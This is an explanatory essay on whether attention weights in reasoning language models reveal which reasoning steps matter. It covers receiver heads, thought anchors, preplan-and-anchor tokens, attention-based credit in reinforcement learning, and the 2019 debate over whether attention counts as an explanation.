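# Attention heads that track earlier reasoning steps, and whether attention shows which steps matter

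## How attention works, and what it would mean for it to explain a reasoning step

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its work before it answers. This work, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words on a hard mathematics problem and include plans, calculations, doubts and fresh starts. Inside the model, attention heads move information from earlier parts of the text to the point where the model is writing. Some heads, called receiver heads, repeatedly attend to the same few sentences. Researchers disagree about what that shows. Some think these sentences are the steps the answer depends on. Others hold that attention weights do not explain a model's output. A third group would accept the weights as evidence, but only after fitting them to experiments in which researchers interfere with the model.

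Attention is appealing partly because it takes little compute to measure. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measured how much a sentence matters by having the model write 100 new continuations from that point. The traces average 144 sentences, so doing this for every sentence in a typical trace would take over 14,000 continuations, whereas a single pass over the finished text yields all the attention weights. However, only people who can run a model themselves can see those weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of it also concerns mathematics, and it may not hold for larger models or other kinds of work.

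### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. It uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

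Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which combines information from several positions. The attention part consists of heads that run in parallel. The original design has 8 heads per layer, and a layer that Bogdan and colleagues plot from their 48-layer model has 40.

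A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, a query, a key and a value. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the key as a label for the information at a position and the value as the content itself. The query belongs to the current position and stands for the kind of information that would be of use there. To match a query with a key, the head multiplies their entries pair by pair and adds up the products, which gives one score for each earlier token. In symbols, for the current position i and an earlier position j:

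aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

outputᵢ = W (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the number of entries in a key, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The head's output is a weighted sum of values, which a learned matrix W converts into a vector that the layer can add to the one at position i. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing as d increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this growth would hamper training. Tokens after position i get a score of minus infinity and hence a weight of zero, so the head can attend only to position i and earlier positions.

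Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a fourth token also scores 2. The total rises to 18.50 and the first token's weight drops to 0.40, although its score is still 2. Each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, so a sentence can lose attention just because another high-scoring sentence is added.

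The weights must also sum to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. In many heads, the first token of the text receives attention regardless of its content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and a large weight on one does not show that its content matters. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this effect in its measurements.

Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, while values and the matrix W determine what information it moves from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two operations are completely separable. An attention weight comes from the first operation alone, which is the basis for the later argument that a weight is not a contribution. The paper also describes the induction head, one of the best understood types of head, which finds an earlier occurrence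 of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, after "Judge Okafor" has appeared once, a second "Judge" makes "Okafor" more likely. Reasoning traces often repeat equations and phrases, so an induction head may well attend to an earlier line because the wording matches, regardless of that line's role in the argument.

### Why researchers look for the used steps in attention

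The feed-forward networks never combine positions. If a model writes in sentence 12 that it should recheck a result, and sentence 43 depends on that note, then some head at some later position must have attended to the tokens of sentence 12. Xu and colleagues proved a formal version of this. A small change at one position alters the output of a head at a later position by at most the attention weight times a factor that depends on the vectors and matrices involved, and the first-order effect is zero if no chain of attention connects the two positions. They used the theorem to work out which inputs to a language model inside a computer program reach its output, but it covers any standard transformer and is the best reason to look in attention for the steps a model used. It does not extend to hybrid models, in which some layers (state-space layers) carry information forward by other means.

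The theorem allows for relays, though. If sentence 43 attends to sentence 30, which attended to sentence 12, then 43 can depend on 12 even when the weights from 43 to 12 are small. Xu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input. The inputs were fields in the prompts of software applications. A trace of 144 sentences has far more places for a relay, so the direct share could be much lower there.

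Attention is also hard to interpret because a token's vector comes to hold information from other tokens. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, pointed this out for recurrent text classifiers, an older design in which the vector at each word reflects the whole input, so the attention weight pertains to the word in its context. The same is true of transformers after the first layer. By the middle layers, the vectors at sentence 12 contain information that heads copied from sentences 1 to 11, so a head that attends to sentence 12 may be retrieving information that came from sentence 3.

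### From tokens to sentences

A long trace has too many attention weights to read token by token. In a trace of 4,208 tokens, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, each head has nearly nine million pairs of a token and an earlier token. Bogdan and colleagues therefore work with sentences, because they consider a sentence more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. For each head, they average the weights between all the tokens of a later sentence and all the tokens of an earlier one.

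Suppose a text has three sentences, A, B and C, each two tokens long. The rows below show how one head divides its attention at the two tokens of C.

| | A, 1st token | A, 2nd token | B, 1st token | B, 2nd token | C, 1st token | C, 2nd token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, 1st token | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, 2nd token | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The entry for C attending to A is the mean of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.25. The entry for C attending to B is the mean of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which is 0.125. Averaging this way for every pair gives a sentence-by-sentence matrix, and a trace of 144 sentences has only about 10,000 such pairs.

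Choosing to average stops long sentences from scoring high merely because they have more tokens. But it can also make a long sentence with one decisive number in it look unimportant. If A had six more tokens that received no attention from the head, its entry would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, below B's, even though A would receive the same total attention as before.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

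It is natural to read the sentences with the highest entries in such a matrix as the important ones, and within the head's own sum this is partly right. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, read attention weights in general this way, as the importance of one vector compared with the rest. Whether a sentence is important to the model's answer is a separate question, and answering it requires an idea of what a good explanation would be.

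Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that writers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A judge who uses a program to predict reoffending may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of its prediction than with none, because the judge will believe the program reasoned that way.

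They also show why an explanation's usefulness is little evidence that it describes how the model reached its answer. A tool could highlight random content words in the input whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using the tool would make better decisions, because the highlights would look sensible exactly when the answer is right, but the highlights would carry no information about how the model produced that answer.

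Reasoning traces make it easy to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. An attention map that highlights "Wait, let me try converting to decimal" but not the arithmetic is plausible because it looks right to anyone who has solved such problems. Tutek and Šnajder confuse the two when they define a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision, then specify it using the words a human reader would judge relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out relying on human judgment in this way, because a person who could tell which words the model relied on would not need an explanation, and a model can be right or wrong for reasons no reader would think of.

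Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task, and range of inputs. An explanation that highlights parts of the input is usually checked by erasure. Deleting the parts it ranks highest should change the output, and deleting those it ranks lowest should not. This check assumes that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report that assumption without endorsing it, and a chain of reasoning will often violate it because each step builds on others.

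### Three claims that need different evidence

"The attention shows that the model used sentence 12" can mean several things. It can mean that a head gives large weights to the tokens in sentence 12, which one can check by reading the weights. It can mean that sentence 12 affects the output, so that the answer or the later text would have been different without it. Testing that requires changing or removing the sentence. Or it can mean that sentence 12 affects the later text through this head. Testing that requires intervening on the head as well, to see whether the sentence then matters less.

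A head can attend heavily to a sentence and pass on nothing, and a sentence can affect the answer through heads other than the one under study. Even if a head attends to a sentence that affects the answer, it may not carry that effect. Suppose that replacing sentence 12 lowers the share of correct answers from 60% to 30%, and that a certain head gives sentence 12 a third of its attention. To test whether the head carries the effect, a researcher switches it off and repeats the comparison. If replacing the sentence now lowers the share from 58% to 28%, the effect travels by some other path. If the share falls only from 58% to 55%, the head was carrying most of the effect. Suppose instead that the researcher only switches the head off, without replacing the sentence, and accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. Then correct answers depend on the head for something, but the experiment does not show whether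 that involves sentence 12.

### Interventions and how researchers score them

The simplest intervention is to delete text and see how the model's probabilities change, but deletion misses redundant content. If the answer depends on a result that the trace states twice, and either statement is enough, deleting one changes nothing. Xu and colleagues prove this for interchangeable copies.

Attention suppression blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, while leaving the text in place. Bogdan and colleagues use it to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. They concede that this condition is unlike any in the model's training, so the disruption itself may cause some of the change.

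Head ablation switches off a head by replacing its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists three common replacements: zero, the head's average output over many other inputs, and its output on one other input. Zeros can push the model outside its normal range of activity. Later components also sometimes make up for the lost output, which Ferrando and colleagues call self-repair, so an ablation with little effect is weaker evidence than it seems that the head is unimportant.

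Resampling cuts the trace off before a sentence and lets the model write on from there, many times over. Bogdan and colleagues compare the answers that follow the original sentence with the answers that follow a sentence of different meaning. The text stays natural, and the comparison captures the total effect of the sentence, including whatever passes through intermediate sentences. (The replacement of a head's output by its output on another input also goes by the name of resampling, but it is an ablation and leaves the text alone.)

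Researchers often score such comparisons with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the second gives low probability to outcomes that the first makes likely. Suppose a model is split evenly between the answers 19 and 20 without a certain sentence, and favours 19 by 90% to 10% with it. The order of the distributions matters, because the divergence is about 0.51 with the even split as the first distribution and about 0.37 with it as the second. The divergence is positive whether the sentence shifts the model towards the right answer or away from it.

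Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two rankings of the sentences agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If four sentences rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by attention and 2, 1, 4, 3 by effect, it is 0.6. Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter whether the top sentence's effect is far larger than the next one's or barely larger. Even a high correlation between attention and effect would not show that the heads attending to the influential sentences are the ones that carry their influence.

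## The view that certain heads pick out the steps that matter

Many heads attend mainly to the last few words, and others spread their attention over most of the text. Neither kind helps much in finding the steps an answer depends on. According to this view, receiver heads are more informative because the later reasoning depends on the sentences they keep attending to.

*Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) reports heads devoted to iterative reasoning, which appear when transformers learn to reason in steps in a controlled setting. Bogdan and colleagues later looked for specialised heads in an ordinary open model, using the long traces it writes on hard mathematics problems. Most of the case for the view comes from their results. They call a sentence with an outsized effect on the rest of the trace a thought anchor.

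### Finding receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on traces from its own larger reasoning model, R1. The study used 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of 10 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model has 1,920 heads to search.

For each head, the search starts from the sentence-by-sentence matrix, with a row for each later sentence and a column for each earlier one. If many later sentences attend to the same earlier one, its column forms a vertical stripe. Bogdan and colleagues therefore take the mean of each column and call it the vertical-attention score. They count only later sentences at least four places further on, because sentences attend to their close neighbours anyway. (One of their appendices instead describes leaving out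 the nearest four, which would make the minimum distance five.)

Take a trace of 14 sentences. The last four get no score, because nothing comes far enough after them, which leaves ten scores. For sentence 9, only sentences 13 and 14 count. If a head's average attention to sentence 9 is 0.08 from sentence 13 and 0.12 from sentence 14, the score is 0.10. Suppose the other nine sentences score 0.01 each. This head clearly favours sentence 9, and kurtosis puts a number on how strongly one score stands out:

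kurtosis = mean of (x − m)⁴ ÷ [mean of (x − m)²]²

Here x stands for each score and m for their mean, which is 0.019. Nine scores lie 0.009 below the mean and one lies 0.081 above it. The mean squared distance is 0.000729 and the mean fourth power of the distances is about 0.0000043, so the kurtosis is about 8.1. Nearly all of that comes from the one distant score, because the fourth power magnifies large distances far more than small ones. For comparison, a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and ten evenly spaced scores (0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10) have a kurtosis of only about 1.8.

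Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over the traces and call the heads with the highest averages receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from later sentences through these heads.

Real scores are far smaller than those in the example. An average sentence in these traces has about 29 tokens, so the mean weight on its tokens cannot exceed 1/29, or about 0.03. But kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution of scores, not their size, so dividing all ten scores by 10 would still give 8.1. A head could therefore send almost all its attention to an attention sink before the trace begins, give most of the small remainder to one sentence, and still rank as a strong receiver head.

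Kurtosis also depends on how many sentences a trace has and how many of them stand out. One prominent sentence gives a kurtosis of 8.1 among 10 sentences and about 98 among 100, while five equally prominent sentences among 100 give about 18. Comparing two models is therefore unfair if their traces differ in length. Trace length doesn't make it unfair to compare two heads on the same traces, although the longest traces can dominate a head's average.

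Researchers must choose how many heads to keep. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 16 to compare types of sentence in the Qwen model, the top 32 in a close study of one problem, and the top 64 for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They explain that they used 64 for the Llama model because the differences were more pronounced. Choosing a cut-off for that reason is likely to make the differences look larger than they are, but the same types of sentence ranked highest with the smaller number.

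### Which sentences the heads attend to

If receiver heads have a special role, the same heads should stand out from one problem to the next. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by computing split-half reliability, the correlation between the heads' kurtosis on one half of the data and their kurtosis on the other half. It was 0.67, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A head whose attention is concentrated in some problems therefore tends to have concentrated attention in others, although the ranking is far from fixed.

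The receiver heads also tend to focus attention on the same sentences. The vertical-attention scores of the top 16 heads correlate with one another at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.45 for random heads. The difference supports the view, but the high correlation among random heads means that much of the agreement among receiver heads can be explained without giving them a special role. All heads process the same text, and a sentence's length and position can affect its score in any head.

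Bogdan and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, sort the sentences into eight types to see which kind the heads favour. Active computation (arithmetic and algebra) makes up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval (such as recalling a formula) 20.1%, plan generation 15.5%, and uncertainty management (doubts and backtracking) 14.0%. The remaining types are problem setup, result consolidation, self-checking and final answers.

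Planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences received the most attention through the receiver heads. Calculations received less, though they are the most common type. Much of the view's appeal comes from this result, which fits an intuitive account of how a long solution is organized. A decision to convert a number to decimal governs everything the model writes until the conversion is done, while the product of two numbers may be needed only once, when the model adds up the terms. Resampling, which doesn't use attention, also ranks planning and uncertainty sentences above calculations, but it ranks self-checking sentences lower.

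The types are rough. GPT-4o labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, though the sentence explains a discrepancy. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the reasoning model's last-layer activity, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.71 on problems it had not seen in training. (F1 combines the share of each type that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and 1 is perfect.) So the labels correspond to differences inside the model. But the classifier might only have picked up on opening words such as "Wait" or "Let me", which would be enough to identify many of the sentences.

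The same possibility applies to the attention result. Planning and doubting sentences often mark the start of a new stretch of work. A head might attend to them because they mark where the current stretch began, and use little of their content. The matrix would show the same stripes either way. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to change what a planning sentence proposes while keeping its form, then check whether the receiver heads' output changes in a way that affects the later text.

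R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave similar results. Planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences each received significantly more attention than both fact retrieval and active computation sentences (p ≤ .01 for all six comparisons), although the differences look smaller than in the Qwen model. However, receiver heads become more common towards the last layers in the Qwen model but not in the Llama model.

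### Whether reasoning models have more of them

Receiver heads would be more interesting if models acquired them by learning to reason. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which lacked DeepSeek's training on reasoning traces, and identified its receiver heads in the same way. They then ranked the sentences by receiver-head score in each model. The reasoning model's top 16 heads gave its highest-ranked sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the base model's top 16 heads gave theirs, and gave low-ranked sentences less.

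This suggests that the training narrowed the model's attention, but Bogdan and colleagues found no difference when they repeated the comparison with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and they call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Both models were given the same text, so differences in what they wrote can't explain the original result. But the traces were unlike the base model's own output, and that alone might have spread its attention more widely.

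A small informal follow-up, *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), compared Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT, which has no special training in reasoning, on 100 solutions to school arithmetic problems. It counted a head as a receiver head if its kurtosis was in the top 1% for its model. That gave 12 of 1,152 heads in the Qwen model and 3 of 272 in Gemma. This cut-off selects about 1% of heads in any model, so the counts cannot show whether reasoning models have more receiver heads.

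The heads' location was more informative, with most in the second half of the Qwen model and in the early layers of Gemma. Late layers are closest to the choice of the next word, so reasoning training could explain this difference, but it may simply be one between model families, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a reasoning model without the late concentration. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* notes two further confounds. Gemma had been trained to follow instructions, so it was not a plain base model, and the two models' traces were not matched for length, which directly affects kurtosis.

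The preference for planning sentences also appears in a third model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on how to stop others from training their models on a model's traces, applied the kurtosis procedure to it and found that many high-scoring sentences involved planning or reflection on the reasoning so far. This is some confirmation, but weaker than if the three models had been trained independently. DeepSeek trained all three on R1's traces, so they may share attention patterns because they learned the same writing style.

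There is little evidence from outside mathematics. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz spent five days applying the methods of *Thought Anchors* to legal reasoning. In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, they report that legal traces have anchors too, but that the anchors found by resampling are mainly sentences about facts. If this holds up, legal traces would be useful for testing whether receiver heads track importance, in which case they should favour the factual sentences, or respond to the form of planning sentences, in which case they should still favour plans.

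### Preplan and anchor tokens

A second line of support comes from work on single tokens. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They sorted the heads by how far back each one attends on average, and called the 30% with the shortest distances local heads and the 30% with the longest distances global heads. They derived a separate measure from each group.

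Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) uses the local heads and measures how far back the model looks when it writes a given token. Future attention influence (FAI) uses the global heads and measures how much attention a token gets afterwards. In symbols, with a for the attention weights averaged over the relevant heads:

WAADₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ · min(t − s, 10)

FAIₛ = mean of aₜₛ over later tokens t

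The "min" counts any distance above 10 as 10, so a token late in the text does not score high just because more text lies behind it. Suppose the local heads at one token put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the one before that. WAAD is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. If the weights at another token are 0.5 on the previous token, 0.3 on the one before it, and 0.2 on a token 40 places back, WAAD is 0.5 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 3.1. Without the limit, it would be 9.1. FAI is close to the vertical-attention score, applied to tokens instead of sentences.

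Li and colleagues observed that WAAD tends to be low inside a set phrase, where each word follows almost automatically from the last, and to jump where a new phrase begins. They call the tokens at these jumps "preplan tokens" and the tokens with high FAI "anchors". Anchors are often key definitions, intermediate results or decisions, and they tend to appear at a jump or just after one. Li and colleagues call this pattern "preplan-and-anchor".

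On 70 problems, 53% of FAI peaks coincided with a WAAD peak or followed one, against 37% if the peaks fell at random. So the pattern is a tendency, and nearly half of the anchors do not fit it. In Llama3.1-8B the figures were 40% and 30%. The model was also less certain at WAAD peaks, where the average entropy of its predictions was 0.36, compared with 0.24 over all tokens. (Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates.)

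Agreement with the receiver heads was stronger. When Li and colleagues computed FAI through receiver heads instead of global heads, 61% of the resulting peaks were also peaks for the global heads, compared with 22% expected by chance. They take this as evidence that the two measures corroborate each other. The overlap does show that the anchors do not depend on the choice of kurtosis. But both measures use the same attention weights on the same text. A head that concentrates on a few distant sentences will often qualify as both a receiver head and a global head, so some of the agreement is automatic if the two groups share many heads.

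The match also shows that heads of this sort exist in a base model, which weakens the idea that they come from training on long reasoning. Such training may strengthen heads that already exist, as the result for Qwen-14B suggests.

### Changing the anchors

So far the evidence concerns where attention goes. Li and colleagues also tested whether anchors affect the later text. At a chosen position, they replaced the model's token with each of the most probable candidates and let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. They then compared the content words of the new and original continuations using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If each continuation uses 10 distinct content words and they share 6, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.

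Changing tokens with high FAI gave an average similarity of 0.534, and changing tokens with low FAI gave 0.631. The high-FAI tokens had the larger effect in 87% of trials. These results support the view, and they are stronger evidence than any pattern in the attention weights because they come from an intervention. The difference is modest, though. Even changing tokens that receive little later attention altered over a third of the vocabulary by this measure.

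The comparison does not explain why the effect is larger. Tokens that later text attends to are often numbers, names or other content words, while tokens with the lowest scores are more likely to sit inside a fixed phrase. Replacing "25" with "35" will change later lines because they repeat and use the number, whereas replacing "then" with "so" seldom changes anything. Sorting tokens into content words and function words, without looking at attention, could produce a similar difference. A more demanding test would compare tokens of the same kind and at similar positions that differ only in FAI.

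The test also measures wording rather than correctness. A continuation that solves the problem another way can differ from the original and still reach the same answer. In Li and colleagues' examples, changing an anchor sometimes alters the answer and sometimes only the strategy.

### Rewarding the anchors

Li and colleagues then used the two measures in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They started from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage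 of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt, so a decisive choice and a filler word get equal credit. Li and colleagues multiply the advantage by 1.5 at selected tokens, which gives the checker's verdict more weight there without changing the verdict. In the example, a selected token would get an advantage of about 2.60 in a correct attempt and −0.87 in a wrong one.

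They tried three ways of selecting the tokens. Local-chunk credit picks those where WAAD changes most from one token to the next. Global-anchor credit picks the 40% with the highest FAI. Coupled rhythm credit also starts from high FAI, but if the words just before an anchor leave the model little choice about it, part of the anchor's bonus goes to the preplan token that introduced it. The attention weights come from one extra pass over each finished attempt, which added 2% to 3.3% to the time per training step.

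For comparison, they gave the same kind of bonus to random tokens and to high-entropy tokens. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The mathematics columns show averages over five benchmarks. "1K" and "8K" are limits of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown, 4B model | Question answering, 4B model | Mathematics, 4B model, 1K | Mathematics, 8B model, 1K | Mathematics, 4B model, 8K |
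|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Local-chunk | 59.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Global-anchor | 60.4 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Coupled rhythm | 63.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

All three rules beat plain GRPO in every column. In mathematics, giving extra credit to random or high-entropy tokens improved scores very little, so neither a larger training signal nor a focus on uncertain tokens explains the gains there. On Countdown, extra credit for high-entropy tokens added 5.1 points, about half of the best rule's 10.5. The rules also worked in other models. For instance, coupled rhythm credit raised the average score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 47.3 to 49.3.

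In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues gave the bonus to the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI, and the 8B model's average fell to 33.1, more than 6 points below plain GRPO. Giving it to the bottom 40% under the local rule produced an average of 37.6. Since giving the bonus to random tokens made little difference, FAI evidently separates tokens that are worth extra credit from tokens that are not.

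### What the training gains can show

Two details make it harder to interpret the gains as a finding about pivotal steps. First, the bonus goes to 40% of all tokens, far more than a handful of decisive ones. Second, the result is sensitive to that percentage. With the coupled rule, the 8B model averaged 43.2 with 40% of tokens, but 40.6 with 20%, 40.2 with 60% and 40.7 with 80%. If the ranking put the most important tokens first, the score would probably rise and fall gradually around the best percentage. Instead, the score is high only at 40% and nearly equal at the other three settings. The published scores have no margins of error, so some of that peak could be due to chance or to choosing the best setting.

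The choice of layers matters even more. The gains in the table use attention from five layers in the middle third of the model. With the same rule, the 4B model averaged 39.2 using the middle layers, 36.4 using the top third, 36.6 using the bottom third and 35.1 using layers from the whole network. Plain GRPO, which uses no attention, scored 37.1, so only the middle layers improved on it. But the global heads matched the receiver heads most closely in the top third, where they shared 67% of peaks. The two methods' anchors therefore overlap most in layers that did not help training, which weakens the case for citing the gains as support for receiver heads.

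Even a large and stable gain would be evidence about training, not about which tokens matter to an answer, because a token can matter without being worth extra credit. In one problem that Li and colleagues use, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 5 more than half of Raymond's 40. The model writes that Aaron has 20 + 5 = 25 and later subtracts 2 to get 23. The answer depends entirely on the "25", but once the model has written "20 + 5 =", it is almost certain to write "25" next. Training raises a token's probability by less and less as that probability approaches 1, so extra credit at "25" would barely change the model.

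Conversely, suppose a model often has to choose between two methods, one of which works slightly more often. Extra credit at the word where it chooses could improve its average over thousands of problems. But in any single trace, both methods might have led to the right answer, in which case the choice made no difference to it. Training gains reflect what a model can learn from many attempts, so they don't show what would have happened in one trace if a step had been different, which is what causal importance means.

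The gains also don't establish that the anchors have their effect through the heads used to find them. FAI could be good at finding meaningful tokens even if the later text gets most of their content through other heads. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about useful explanations applies here.

Li and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. After the replacement test, they write that FAI reflects a capacity that "causally governs" how the model plans and carries out its reasoning. Later, when discussing the scope of their method, they say that they do not treat attention maps as unbiased explanations or complete causal accounts, and that they use the measures to locate influential positions. The second statement fits their experiments better. One could test the link to causal importance more directly by selecting tokens through resampling, giving them the same bonus, and comparing the gain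 with that from FAI. If the two methods chose largely the same tokens and brought similar gains, this would support using attention in place of resampling to save compute in this kind of training.

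## The view that attention weights are not explanations

The case against reading attention as an explanation predates reasoning models. It began in 2019 with text classifiers, and researchers later added objections specific to transformers. The sceptics accept that attention moves information, but deny that the size of an attention weight shows how much a word or sentence contributed to the output. Bogdan and colleagues, whose work on receiver heads is the main evidence on the other side, partly agree. They write that attention weights do not necessarily imply causal links, and treat attention as a plausible route by which an important sentence could influence later ones.

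### Two tests in text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word that reflects its context. A single attention layer weights these vectors, and a classifier predicts from the weighted sum. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, and answering questions about news articles.

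They measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient measure is how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives average tau values, and for tasks with two classes it covers only one of them.

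| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts on baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on a little over two thirds of the pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on half. The simple model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer, and its weights agree with the gradients far better. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the low agreement comes from the LSTM's vectors, each of which may reflect every word in the text. They admit that a long tail of irrelevant words could depress tau, and that the rankings might agree well on the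 few top words. But the gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed better with each other than attention did with either, which noise from irrelevant words would not explain by itself.

For the second property, they kept the trained model and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. For this review, they found a set that put more weight on "was" and still gave 0.01. Such alternatives were common across the datasets. The main exception was texts the model classed as showing diabetes. A few words probably decide those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

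Such alternatives can arise because different sets of weights can give the same weighted sum. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a sum of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The two sets put weight on entirely different words, but the classifier receives the same input.

### The reply that an explanation need not be unique

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the idea that an explanation must be the only one, writing that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Even if the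 classifier could have reached the same score by attending to "was", that doesn't show that it did so.

They then ran four tests on the two-class tasks. In the first, they trained models with equal weights on every word. This barely lowered the F1 score on news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, but lowered it from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset. If a model performs just as well with equal weights, altering its weights should be expected to have little effect, so they dropped the two news datasets. In the second test, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. On the diabetes dataset's negative examples, the weights varied a lot between these ordinary runs, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

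For the third, they trained a single adversary to imitate the original model's predictions on all texts while attending to different words. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries with clearly different attention and nearly unchanged F1. But at a given level of agreement in predictions, the adversary's attention usually could not move as far from the original's as it could in the search on individual texts. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this test is informative, because a model trained to copy another's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and probably towards similar attention.

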